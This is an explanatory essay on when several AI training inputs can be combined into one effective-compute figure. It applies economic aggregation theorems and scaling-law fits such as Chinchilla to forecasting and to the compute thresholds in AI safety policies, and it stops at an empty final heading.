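# When several AI training inputs can be summarized by one effective-compute number

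## What an effective-compute number is and what it is used for

Effective compute measures how good an AI model is by the amount of training compute a fixed reference recipe would need to match its performance. The recipe specifies the algorithm, the data and the rule for splitting the budget between a bigger model and more data. Developers improve their models by buying more hardware, gathering better data, finding better algorithms and adding stages of training, all at the same time. Forecasters of AI progress rely on effective compute because it combines the effects of these improvements into a single trend they can extend.

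### The inputs to a training run

A large language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that are set during training. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used in training, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training a standard language model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 8.3 trillion tokens uses roughly 10^25 FLOP.

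Training begins with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text and adjusts its parameters after each error. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the pretrained model's average error on text it has not seen, so lower is better. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterward. The model attempts problems, a program or a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. Generating the attempts also uses compute, but the RL stage does not affect pretraining loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes loss as a measure of how well a raw pretrained model compresses text, and RL as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants.

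Scaling laws describe how loss falls as developers increase compute while keeping the training recipe fixed. The curve is smooth and close to a power law over several orders of magnitude of compute. Developers can fit it to small runs and extend it to estimate the loss a much larger run would reach, or the compute needed to reach a given loss.

### Isoquants and the substitution rate

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs turn into output. Here the output is a model's capability, and the inputs are parameters, tokens, data quality, algorithms and RL compute.

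As a toy example, suppose that a model's loss is 1/N + 1/D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, each in some convenient unit. The loss is 1 with 2 units of each, with 1.5 units of parameters and 3 of tokens, or with 3 units of parameters and 1.5 of tokens. These three combinations lie on one isoquant, the set of input combinations that give the same output.

The substitution rate is how much of one input replaces one unit of another at constant output. Economists call it the marginal rate of technical substitution. In the toy case, it equals D²/N². With two units each of parameters and tokens, a small addition of parameters replaces an equal amount of tokens. With 1.5 units of parameters and 3 of tokens, the same addition replaces four times as many tokens because parameters are the scarce input.

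In this example, compute is proportional to N × D. The balanced run uses 4 units of compute, and each lopsided run uses 4.5 to reach the same loss of 1. No other split reaches that loss with less than 4 units, so the balanced run is compute-optimal, meaning that its split of inputs gives the best result for its compute. A raw compute figure doesn't show how a run split its inputs, so a forecaster who relies on it can overestimate what a badly balanced run achieved.

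### Reading a gain off a curve

The factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed for the same performance is its compute-equivalent gain. The term and a procedure for measuring it come from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*:

1. Train a model compute-optimally with compute C, without the improvement, and record its performance.
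2. Train another with the same C and the improvement, and record the new performance.
3. Estimate C', the compute at which the unimproved recipe would reach that new performance, again with an optimal split.
4. Divide: the gain is C'/C.

Take an invented test on which scores rise by 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score, reference recipe | Score, new recipe |
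|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10^24 | 44 | 50 |
| 10^25 | 50 | 56 |
| 4 × 10^25 | 56 | 62 |

The new recipe scores 56 with 10^25 FLOP, and the reference recipe needs 4 × 10^25 FLOP to reach the same score. The gain is therefore 4, and a run of the new recipe that physically used 10^25 FLOP counts as 4 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute. The gain is also 4 at a score of 50, which the new recipe reaches with a quarter of the compute the reference recipe needs. On a graph with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, the gain is the horizontal distance between the two recipes' curves.

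Let R(C) be the performance that the reference recipe reaches with compute C. A model with performance p has effective compute E = R⁻¹(p), and if its developers used compute C, the efficiency gain is G = E/C. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, writes the same relation in its newsletter as effective compute equals efficiency gain times training compute.

The two approaches agree here only because the invented curves are parallel, an assumption that Epoch AI calls an oversimplification. If an improvement helps large runs more than small ones, the gain depends on the size of the run. The extra compute that old algorithms would need to match new ones then differs from the compute that new algorithms would save in matching old ones. People often conflate the two, according to *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, and there is little reliable experimental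 evidence on how much they differ.

The size of a gain also depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues worked from published results rather than running experiments, so they could often give only a lower bound. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters and access to tools such as a calculator, beat the much larger GPT-3 on benchmarks for facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those benchmarks was more than 20. In their survey, gains were most uneven for InstructGPT, a method of fine-tuning a model on human instructions and preferences. They put its gain above 3,900 at following instructions and above 130 on some other language benchmarks, but found no gain on many more, so no single multiplier describes the method. They present the measure as a rough guide to an improvement's significance, which seems right.

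### From image classifiers to safety policies

The idea in its present form goes back to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), in which Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. The target was 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, where an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses. They retrained later networks and counted the operations each one used to reach that accuracy. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. That network needed 22 times fewer passes through the data and half as many operations per pass.

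The 44-fold gain depends on the baseline. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and Hernandez and Brown note that the gain would have been 30-fold if its developers had stopped there.

The compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and efficiency had improved 25-fold by 2018. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the two to estimate a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. Their baseline was 2012 training scaled up with more compute, parameters and data, plus some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that." They called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest. The 25-fold figure comes from image classifiers at one level of accuracy, while the 300,000-fold figure describes the largest runs of any kind. In machine translation, they had found a 61-fold efficiency gain in only three years. Where an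 old method would need an astronomical amount of compute to catch up, they advised looking at the whole scaling curve, because one factor taken from it may not mean much. Later users of the concept have not always followed this advice.

A follow-up by Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to a hundred computer-vision models. It estimated a doubling time of nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months, and found that the older method's estimate could vary about tenfold depending on the accuracy target. Algorithms appear to have contributed little when the target is easy, because early networks can reach it with modest extra compute, and nearly everything when it is hard, because those networks might need arbitrarily large amounts.

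Companies and regulators had a practical reason to want such a measure: a rule that applies to every model above a certain raw compute becomes less informative as algorithms improve, because developers need less and less compute for a given capability (*Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). Effective compute is supposed to correct for that. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public set of safety commitments, Anthropic (2023) promised to test models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and named loss on a test set as one way to track it. Three months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out a test at every doubling, and the commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* compared this shorter interval favorably with Anthropic's.

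Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept a fourfold increase in effective compute as a trigger for a full assessment, and defined effective compute by the performance of a pretrained model. Improvements from fine-tuning and better prompting had a separate trigger, six months of calendar time, because the company had no metric for their effect. But the policy did count those improvements when it defined a dramatic acceleration of AI research. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold and post-training enhancements 3-fold, which multiply to about 35-fold a year. The threshold was two years of such progress within one year, or about 1,000-fold. It depends heavily on the factor of 3, which was an informal estimate. Without that factor, the annual figure falls to about 12 and the two-year figure to about 140.

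The later policies rely less on the number. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its threshold for self-improving AI in model generations, as an advance like the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers to doubling the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities and uses effective compute to illustrate this. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the "effective scaleup" is 9-fold, and a year at double the rate would bring about 81-fold.

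Forecasters do the same multiplication. They estimate how fast physical compute will grow and how fast software will improve, then extend the product until it reaches the level at which they expect some capability to appear. The software estimate is the less certain one. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It illustrates why this matters with Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" model of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, which originally had a median date of around 2050. Scott Alexander has argued that this date may have been more than a decade too late because the model's estimate of software progress was too low. Models of how quickly AI could speed up its own development also depend on the software factor.

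In late 2026 the debate turned to pretraining loss, the vertical axis of the graph. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss and proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could compare with one another. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to those figures, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. These figures measure the output of training, so converting them to effective compute requires comparing them with a reference curve for the same test text. The result would still leave out whatever the models learned from RL.

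Analysts can nearly always calculate an effective-compute number, because they need only a measure of performance and a reference curve that rises far enough to reach the model's score. Being able to calculate one is therefore no evidence that the inputs combine into one quantity. Suppose two models both have an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. One was trained with the reference recipe and that much physical compute, and the other with the new recipe and a quarter as much. They score the same on the test used to calculate the number. A forecaster who keeps only the number has to assume that they would also respond alike to ten times more compute, a better dataset or the same RL training. When is one such number enough to summarize the inputs?

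## The conditions under which inputs have a common index

Economists faced the question of when one number can summarize several inputs when they tried to measure capital. A factory may contain buildings, lathes and trucks, but a standard model of economic growth represents them all with one quantity. In the early 1950s, the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson complained that students learned to write output as a function of labor and capital, and became professors before asking what the unit of capital was. Robinson's article started a two-decade dispute with Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow of MIT, which Felipe and McCombie (2024) recount in *The Aggregate Production Function and Solow's "Three Denials"*. In a parallel line of work, researchers studied when several inputs can be combined into a single index. Their results are theorems about functions, so they apply to AI training inputs as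 well as to capital goods.

### Weak separability

Divide the inputs into a group x, which the index should cover, and the remaining inputs z. Output is F(x, z). An index of the group exists if there are functions h and G such that

F(x, z) = G(h(x), z).

The aggregator is the function h, which turns the group of inputs x into one number. That number and z are enough to calculate the output.

F_i is the marginal product of input i, the extra output from a small addition of it. The substitution rate between two inputs i and j is F_i/F_j. An index exists if and only if this ratio stays the same when z changes, for every pair of inputs in the group. Economists call this property weak separability. Leontief and Sono discovered it independently, according to Blackorby, Primont and Russell (1975) in *Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation*, and the result is now called the Leontief–Sono theorem.

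One half of the proof follows from the chain rule. If F(x, z) = G(h(x), z), then F_i = G_h × h_i and F_j = G_h × h_j, where G_h is the rate at which output rises with the index. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels G_h and leaves F_i/F_j = h_i/h_j, which does not depend on z.

The other half of the argument starts with the group's isoquants when z is held at a reference value z₀. The substitution rate gives their slope at each point. If that rate does not depend on z, changing z leaves every slope the same, so the curves remain isoquants and only the output on each one changes. The function h(x) = F(x, z₀) labels each curve with its output at the reference value. At any other z, output depends only on z and on which curve x lies on. The argument assumes that the functions are smooth and that more of any input always increases output.

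Brown (1980), in *The Measurement of Capital Aggregates*, gives the example of a firm that, with ten workers, makes 100 units of output from either of two mixes of machines. With twenty workers, it makes 200 units from either mix. The extra workers raise output equally with both mixes, so the number of workers does not affect the trade-off between the machines.

The same check works on training inputs. Let P be pretraining compute, R be RL compute, and Z be the quality of the tools a model can use after training. Here are two invented production functions:

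- P^a R^b × Z has a substitution rate between P and R of aR/(bP). Z does not appear in it, so P^a R^b is an index of the two kinds of compute.
- P^a R^b + PZ has the same rate plus an extra term, Z × R^(1−b)/(b P^a). Better tools make pretraining compute more valuable relative to RL compute, so no index exists.

With a and b both equal to one half, we can compare model A, which has P = 4 and R = 1, to model B, which has P = 1 and R = 9.

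| Z | A, with √(PR) × Z | B, with √(PR) × Z | A, with √(PR) + PZ | B, with √(PR) + PZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 3 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 5 |

When output is √(PR) × Z, model B's output is 1.5 times model A's, regardless of tool quality Z. When output is √(PR) + PZ, B produces more with poor tools and A produces more with good ones. In this second case, no index of P and R alone can rank the two models correctly for every value of Z.

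Solow used Leontief's condition in a 1955 reply to Robinson, and thought that it would seldom hold. Brick buildings and wooden buildings satisfy it, but Brown says that such goods differ only in name. Bulldozers and trucks probably do not, and neither do one-ton and two-ton trucks. If each truck needs one driver, the larger truck is worth more relative to the smaller one when drivers are scarce.

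Solow described one favorable class of cases, in which production has two stages. For example, two kinds of generating equipment make electricity, which is then combined with labor to make the final product. Generating capacity is an index of the equipment because the second stage uses only the electricity. Similarly, if two kinds of chip carry out the same arithmetic at different speeds, and the training run uses only their completed operations, FLOP is an index of the chips. A comparable intermediate product is harder to find for parameters, data and algorithms.

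### Homothetic indexes and two-stage budgets

Weak separability guarantees only an ordering of input combinations. If h is an index of a group of inputs, so is h² or the logarithm of h, because G can undo the change. Saying that one model has twice the index of another therefore has no fixed meaning under weak separability alone.

For the index to have proportional units, the aggregator must also be homothetic, meaning that the rates at which inputs substitute for one another depend only on the inputs' proportions, not their scale. The index can then be written so that it doubles whenever every input in the group doubles. For example, P × R quadruples when P and R both double, so the version that doubles is its square root, √(PR).

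For the aggregator P + √R, no relabeling of the isoquants can produce an index that always doubles when the inputs double. The aggregator equals 3 both for P = 1 with R = 4 and for P = 2 with R = 1, but doubling the inputs gives 4.83 in the first case and 5.41 in the second. Any relabeling would assign the two original bundles the same value and the two doubled bundles different values, so it could not double in both cases.

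The toy loss function 1/N + 1/D, with N parameters and D tokens, is homothetic because its substitution rate, D²/N², depends only on the ratio of D to N. Its index is ND/(N + D), and the loss is the reciprocal of the index. Compute in this example is N × D, and a run's effective compute is four times the square of its index. Both quadruple when N and D double. An unbalanced run with N = 1.5 and D = 3 uses 4.5 units of compute but has an index of 1, so its effective compute is 4.

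Homotheticity also gives the index a price per unit that is the same at every scale, so price times quantity equals spending. Suppose P costs 1 per unit and R costs 4. The cheapest way to obtain one unit of √(PR) is to buy 2 units of P and half a unit of R, which costs 4. Ten units take 20 of P and 5 of R, which cost 40, so the price is 4 per unit in both cases. If the index is instead P + √R, which is not homothetic, and both inputs cost 1 per unit, then one unit of the index costs 0.75 and ten units cost 9.75, so the price per unit depends on how many units the developer buys.

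Robert Strotz proposed in the 1950s that households budget in two stages. They first divide their income among broad categories such as food and housing, and then spend each amount without looking at the others. Gorman (1959), in *Separable Utility and Aggregation*, worked out when such a household can make the first division knowing only one price index per category. Blackorby, Primont and Russell separate the conditions for the two stages. The second stage, spending each category's money well given only that category's prices, requires only weak separability. Dividing the income requires more. If preferences are weakly separable, each category has a price index and a quantity index whose product is its spending only when each category is also homothetic. Gorman found one other structure that allows the division to use price indexes alone, in which the benefits of the categories add up and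 each category can depart from homotheticity in a limited way.

*Homothetic Separability and Consumer Budgeting* (Blackorby, Nissen and colleagues, 1970) constructs a step-by-step budgeting procedure and proves that it is consistent exactly when the utility function is separable into homothetic parts. An AI company's managers would need the same structure to divide money between training and other work using only the price of effective compute, while the training team chooses between pretraining and RL.

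### One output, and four demands on an index

If the group contains every input and there is only one output, the condition holds automatically, because nothing is left in z that could change the substitution rates. Output is then an index of the inputs, with h(x) = F(x). Baqaee and Farhi (2018), in *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions*, exclude this case as trivial by considering only groups that leave out at least one input.

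Effective compute on a single test is an example of the trivial case. On the invented test used earlier, a score of 56 and an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP describe the same level of performance, and the reference curve converts one into the other however the inputs interact. Forecasters and companies usually want more than a relabeled score, and their demands fall into four groups.

| Demand | What the user wants | What has to be true |
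|---|---|---|
| Several outputs | One index for several tests or skills | Substitution rates are the same for every output |
| Excluded inputs | An index that leaves some inputs out | Substitution rates inside the group do not change with the inputs outside it |
| Proportional units | An index that doubles when every input doubles, or at least grows by a constant factor | The aggregator is homothetic |
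| Changed recipe | The same ratios between models whichever recipe is the reference | Each recipe is equivalent to the reference recipe with compute multiplied by a constant |

Requiring one index to work for several tests is a form of weak separability in which the choice of test takes the place of z. If F_k(x) is the score on test k, one index covers all the tests when F_k(x) = G_k(h(x)) with the same h for each. Suppose the score is √(PR) + 0.25P on one test and √(PR) + P on another, where P is pretraining compute and R is RL compute. Model A, with P = 4 and R = 1, scores 3 on the first test and 6 on the second. Model B, with P = 1 and R = 9, scores 3.25 and 4. Model B does better on the first test and model A on the second, so no single index of P and R can predict both results. Pretraining loss and programming skill are a clearer example. RL compute can raise scores on programming problems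 but leaves pretraining loss unchanged, so no single index of P and R can determine both.

An analyst can choose weights for the tests and treat the weighted average as the output. An index then exists trivially, but other weights may rank the models differently. The MIT economist Franklin Fisher found that outputs can be aggregated across firms only if all firms make the same basket of goods and differ just in scale, a condition he restates in *Aggregate Production Functions* (1981). By analogy, a single capability score would lose no information if every developer's models had the same profile of strengths.

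Anthropic's 2025 safety policy defined effective compute by the performance of a pretrained model and tracked fine-tuning and prompting separately. That number is fine as a measure of the pretrained model alone. But the company could use it, together with the amount of fine-tuning, to predict the finished model's capabilities only if fine-tuning didn't change the trade-offs among pretraining inputs. If better fine-tuning made high-quality data more valuable relative to extra parameters, two pretrained models with equal effective compute could end up with different capabilities after the same fine-tuning.

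The same policy also required proportional units, because it called for a new assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute is measured in FLOP on the reference recipe, so a fourfold increase always means four times as much reference compute. But using four times as much physical compute with the developer's actual recipe may not raise effective compute fourfold, because the increase depends on how the actual recipe compares with the reference recipe at different scales.

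### Improvements that act like extra compute

Fisher's best-known theorem concerns firms that own different kinds of machine. The machines stay where they are, while workers move to the firms where they produce most. Under constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling a firm's machines and workers doubles its output, the machines of all the firms combine into one quantity of capital only if technical differences between firms are capital-augmenting. This means that one unit of any kind of machine is equivalent to a fixed number of units of any other kind (Fisher 1981, *On the Simultaneous Existence of Full and Partial Capital Aggregates*).

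Suppose that K old machines and L workers produce √(KL), while K new machines and L workers produce √(4KL). One new machine is then equivalent to four old ones. An economy with five of each kind and 25 workers produces the most by putting 5 workers on the old machines and 20 on the new ones, for a total output of 25. Counting the capital as 5 + 4 × 5 = 25 old machines gives the same output, √(25 × 25) = 25. If the new machines instead produced K^0.75 L^0.25, the number of old machines equivalent to one new machine would depend on how many workers the economy had, so no fixed conversion rate would work.

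Brown calls the requirement highly restrictive because it treats all capital goods as amounts of the same good. In a school, for instance, classroom sound equipment would have to count as some fixed multiple of the desks.

The counterpart for algorithms is the production function

F(C, A) = G(AC),

where C is compute, split in the best way for the recipe, and A is a number that describes the recipe. A recipe with an A of 4 gives the same result as a recipe with an A of 1 and four times the compute, and it does so at every scale. Forecasters who multiply a growth rate for compute by a growth rate for algorithms are assuming this form.

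For effective-compute ratios to stay the same when the reference recipe changes, the two recipes' performance curves must differ only by a constant factor in compute. Let R₀(C) and R₁(C) be the performance of two possible reference recipes at compute C. A model with performance p has effective compute E₀ on the first scale, where R₀(E₀) = p, and E₁ on the second, where R₁(E₁) = p. Models have the same order on both scales because both scales rise with performance. The ratios between all models are also the same only if E₀ = kE₁ for some constant k, and substituting this into the two equations gives R₁(C) = R₀(kC). On a graph with a logarithmic compute axis, one recipe's curve is then the other's shifted sideways.

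A scale-dependent improvement, whose compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute, breaks this condition. Suppose the reference recipe again scores 50 at 10^25 FLOP and gains 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, while a new recipe scores 50 at 10^24 FLOP and gains 12 points per tenfold increase. At 10^24 FLOP, the new recipe's gain is 10, since the reference recipe needs 10^25 FLOP for the same score. At 10^26 FLOP, the new recipe scores 74, which would take the reference recipe about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, so the gain is 25. A developer who moves from the smaller run to the larger one with the new recipe increases physical compute 100-fold. Effective compute grows about 250-fold if the old recipe is the reference, and 100-fold if the new one is. Both figures are correct, so a forecaster who uses either one has to state which recipe is the reference.

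Fisher's theorem is about adding up capital across firms, whereas a single training run is one producer, so the theorem resembles G(AC) only in form. It applies more directly when an analyst adds up inputs across several developers, for example to estimate the effective compute of a whole country. The condition on excluded inputs is harder to meet in that case than for one firm. Fisher considered firms with two kinds of capital, plant and equipment, and let one firm's output be a constant times plant^α × equipment^β × labor^γ. If the other firms have suitable production functions, an index of all capital across the firms exists. But no index of equipment alone exists, whatever the other firms are like, because more plant in that firm makes its equipment more productive relative to the equipment elsewhere. Similarly, good data could make one developer's compute more valuable than another's,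 so that there would be no index of compute across developers even if there were one of compute and data together.

Inputs must meet restrictive conditions to have a common index even when machines can move to where they are most useful. In his paper on mobile capital, Fisher let all inputs move freely and found, still under constant returns, that two firms share an index in either of two cases. Their aggregators may be the same, or their production functions may differ only by a constant multiplier on the aggregate. Two developers could meet the first condition by combining parameters, data and compute in the same way, even if they used the result to make products differently. They could meet the second by combining them differently, provided that a constant multiplier accounted for the whole difference in how much the result contributed. In *The Existence of Input and Output Aggregates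 in Aggregate Production Functions*, Blackorby and Schworm (1988) stress that restrictive conditions also apply to efficiently allocated inputs, such as different types of labor.

### Fixed relative prices

John Hicks showed that a group of goods behaves like a single good if their prices always change in the same proportion. This condition allows an index with almost no restriction on technology. In *Aggregation Problems in the Measurement of Capital*, Diewert (1980) describes this composite-commodity theorem and separability with proportional units as the two most general justifications for combining goods.

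The theorem works because the buyer always picks the best bundle they can afford. With fixed relative prices, total spending on the group determines which bundles are affordable, so the buyer's output depends on that spending and on z.

The function √(PR) + PZ has no index of P and R in the Leontief–Sono sense. Suppose both inputs cost 1 per unit and the budget is 10. When Z is 0, the best choice is 5 units of each, and output is 5. When Z is 1, the best choice is about 8.5 units of P and 1.5 of R, and output is about 12.1. Doubling the budget doubles output in both cases, so spending is still a good index of the two inputs.

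If the price of R rises to 4, the best output from a budget of 10 falls by half when Z is 0, but by only 12% when Z is 1. Correcting the spending figure for the price rise would therefore require a different adjustment for each value of Z. Robinson made a similar objection to measuring capital by its value, because the same machines can have a different value when wages and profits change.

Diewert thought that approximately fixed relative prices may be enough for empirical work. If relative prices vary randomly around constant proportions, the error has a constant average, which a fitted production function can absorb. But a lasting shift in the proportions changes the function itself. Van Eenoo, in *Theoretically Valid Aggregates in the Absence of Homothetic Preferences, Separable Utility*, applied a more general version of the theorem to purchases of beef, pork and poultry. This version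 allows relative prices within the group to vary, as long as they do so independently of the group's overall price index.

Hicks's theorem could justify using spending to measure the inputs that developers buy for AI training, over a period when chips, electricity and licensed data keep the same relative prices. If compute becomes cheaper year after year while expert-written data does not, the theorem no longer justifies this. The theorem is also of little use for algorithms, which have no price per unit. If a company publishes a better training method, others can use it for free.

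### Exact conditions and useful approximations

In 1955 Solow wrote that Leontief's condition "will not often be even approximately satisfied in the real world." Two years later he still used an aggregate production function in his famous study of American growth, and in 1966 he described the concept as either "an illuminating parable" or a device for handling data. He thought economists should use the device while it gives good empirical results, and abandon it when it stops doing so or something better comes along. Fisher, Solow and Kearl took a similar view in 1977, after simulations in which aggregate functions often worked even though the exact conditions failed. They advised handling such functions "gingerly."

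Felipe and McCombie regard this as an evasion, and the direct evidence on capital supports them. They report that Daniel Wilson tested the conditions for a single capital stock on firm-level data in 2009 and strongly rejected them. High-tech equipment tended to complement low-tech equipment and to replace other high-tech equipment. Software saved labor, while trucks and general-purpose machinery were associated with more of it. Hiring more workers would therefore change how much software would make up for having one less truck, which weak separability rules out.

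An index that fails a statistical test of the exact conditions may still be useful, because a small violation might do little harm. However, *Approximate Aggregation and the Leontief Conditions* (Fisher, 1969) shows that an approximate index requires the Leontief conditions to hold approximately too, unless the functions become more and more irregular as the approximation improves. Intuitively, two curves can stay close together while their slopes differ widely only if at least one of them wiggles. A forecaster who believes in smooth scaling laws can hardly rely on that exception.

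Baqaee and Farhi show that, for small enough changes, any group of inputs has an approximate index whose weights match each input's share of revenue or cost. The approximation generally fails once the changes are large enough to alter those shares. They also show that a slight change to an economy that satisfies the conditions for exact aggregation is enough to violate them.

The invented function √(PR) + PZ illustrates the size of an index's errors. At P = R = 2 and Z = 1, output is 4. A 1% increase in P raises output by about 0.75%, and a 1% increase in R raises it by about 0.25%, so the local index is P^0.75 R^0.25. If R rises by 10%, the index predicts an output of 4.096, and the true output is 4.098. If R rises 100-fold, the index predicts 12.6, and the true output is 22. Better tools, represented by a higher Z, also change the weights, which become 0.875 and 0.125 when Z is 3. An analyst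 can reduce the error by updating the weights as the inputs change, as a Divisia index does, but needs to know how the weights change.

The case for an approximate index depends on how much the inputs change and whether they change together. If developers always increased every input in the same proportion, any one of them would track the whole group. M. Ishaq Nadiri, in a 1970 survey that Felipe and McCombie quote, thought that aggregate production functions gave reasonable estimates mainly because economic data moved within a narrow range. AI forecasters cannot rely on a narrow range, because training compute has grown by several orders of magnitude.

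## Model size and amount of data

Pretraining a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, so a compute figure already combines model size and amount of data into one number. Researchers have measured loss for hundreds of combinations of the two, so we can check the conditions for an index against their measurements.

### The best split of a compute budget

The standard formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final loss with

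L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and tokens, because text isn't perfectly predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having finitely many parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on finitely many tokens. The formula became known as the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test it. Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher, a model four times its size, but was trained on more than four times as many tokens and did better on a wide range of tasks.

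With a fixed budget C = 6ND, a developer who makes the model 1% larger has to cut the tokens by about 1%. The larger model lowers the loss by about 1% of aA/N^a, and the missing tokens raise it by about 1% of bB/D^b. At the best split these two effects cancel:

aA/N^a = bB/D^b.

Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving gives the compute-optimal model size and number of tokens:

N = G × (C/6)^(b/(a+b)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(a/(a+b)), where G = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b)).

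The optimal number of tokens per parameter, D/N, is therefore proportional to C^((a−b)/(a+b)). It stays constant only if a = b. If b is larger than a, the data term shrinks faster with more tokens than the model-size term does with more parameters, so the model should grow faster than the dataset.

Equal exponents are also the condition for the law to be homothetic. The substitution rate between parameters and tokens is

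(aA/bB) × D^(b+1)/N^(a+1).

Doubling both N and D multiplies this rate by 2^(b−a), so the rate stays the same only if a = b. The toy loss 1/N + 1/D is the special case where both exponents equal 1. The constant E doesn't affect the test, because it changes the loss on each isoquant but not the isoquant's shape.

### Measured exponents

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the optimal split in three ways and found that the best model size grows as C^0.50, C^0.49 or C^0.46. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow about equally, whereas Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised in 2020 that most extra compute should go to larger models. The 0.46 estimate came from fitting the formula, which gave an a of about 0.34 and a b of about 0.28. Taken literally, a and b are unequal, and the reported interval for the exponent of C, 0.454 to 0.455, would rule out 0.50.

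That interval was too narrow. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 245 of the original data points from the colors and positions of dots in a published figure, then refitted the formula without five outliers. They calculated that an interval so narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text made the fit even worse. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new fit implies about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

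Besiroglu and colleagues found that the optimal model size grows with training compute C as C^0.513, with a standard error of about 0.018. Equal exponents on model size and data would give 0.5, which is within one standard error of that estimate, so these data don't rule out homotheticity.

The result is different for chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games to study how pretraining affects later reinforcement learning (*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*). They fitted the Chinchilla law to 64 runs and obtained 0.401 for a and 0.679 for b, which differ by several times the stated uncertainty of either.

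| Fit | a | b | Optimal model size | Optimal tokens | Change in tokens per parameter over a 1,000-fold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, original | 0.339 | 0.285 | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | × 1.8 |
| Language, replicated | 0.348 | 0.366 | C^0.51 | C^0.49 | × 0.84 |
| Chess | 0.401 | 0.679 | C^0.63 | C^0.37 | × 0.17 |

At the compute budgets in the chess experiments, the best models used more than 20 tokens per parameter, but this ratio fell toward 20 as compute grew.

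The exponents determine whether effective compute has the proportional units that forecasters assume. In the homothetic case, doubling both parameters and tokens always quadruples effective compute. With the replicated language constants, the same doubling multiplies it by 3.9 to 4.1, depending on which input is scarce. With the chess constants, the multiplier ranges from 3.0 for a model very short of parameters to 6.5 for one very short of data.

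More recent fits for language do not settle the matter. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that both exponents are 1/3, and reports that the Chinchilla data and a second large set of runs, called Farseer, agree with this. But Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the ordinary Chinchilla law makes systematic errors when a run has far too many or too few tokens for its size. They raised the sum of the two terms to a power k:

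L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k.

The extra exponent, k, changes the loss assigned to each isoquant but not the formula for the best split, so the test is still whether a equals b. Letting k vary does change the fitted values of a and b, though. On the Farseer runs, a was 0.32 and b was 0.39, so the optimal number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows. On a grid of the team's own runs, a was 0.73 and b was 0.63, so the ratio rises. The team also estimated the optimal ratio on Farseer directly from the slopes of the measured losses, without assuming the formula, and it fell roughly as C^−0.14. Extrapolated to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the ordinary Chinchilla fit gives an optimum of about 380 tokens per parameter, while the other estimates give 20 to 40.

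The best balance between model size and data also depends on architecture. For spiking language models, whose artificial neurons communicate in discrete pulses, *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) reports that the optimal model size grows as C^0.56 to C^0.60, and that tokens per parameter fall from 4.9 to 3.5 over the compute budgets tested.

For ordinary language models, equal exponents are a fair approximation over a few orders of magnitude of compute. Beyond that range, the ratio of data to model size may change, and the studies disagree about the direction. Videau and colleagues suspect that some of the disagreement comes from how each team tuned settings such as the learning rate. If so, homotheticity would depend on the whole training recipe.

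### Compute-optimal runs need only one number

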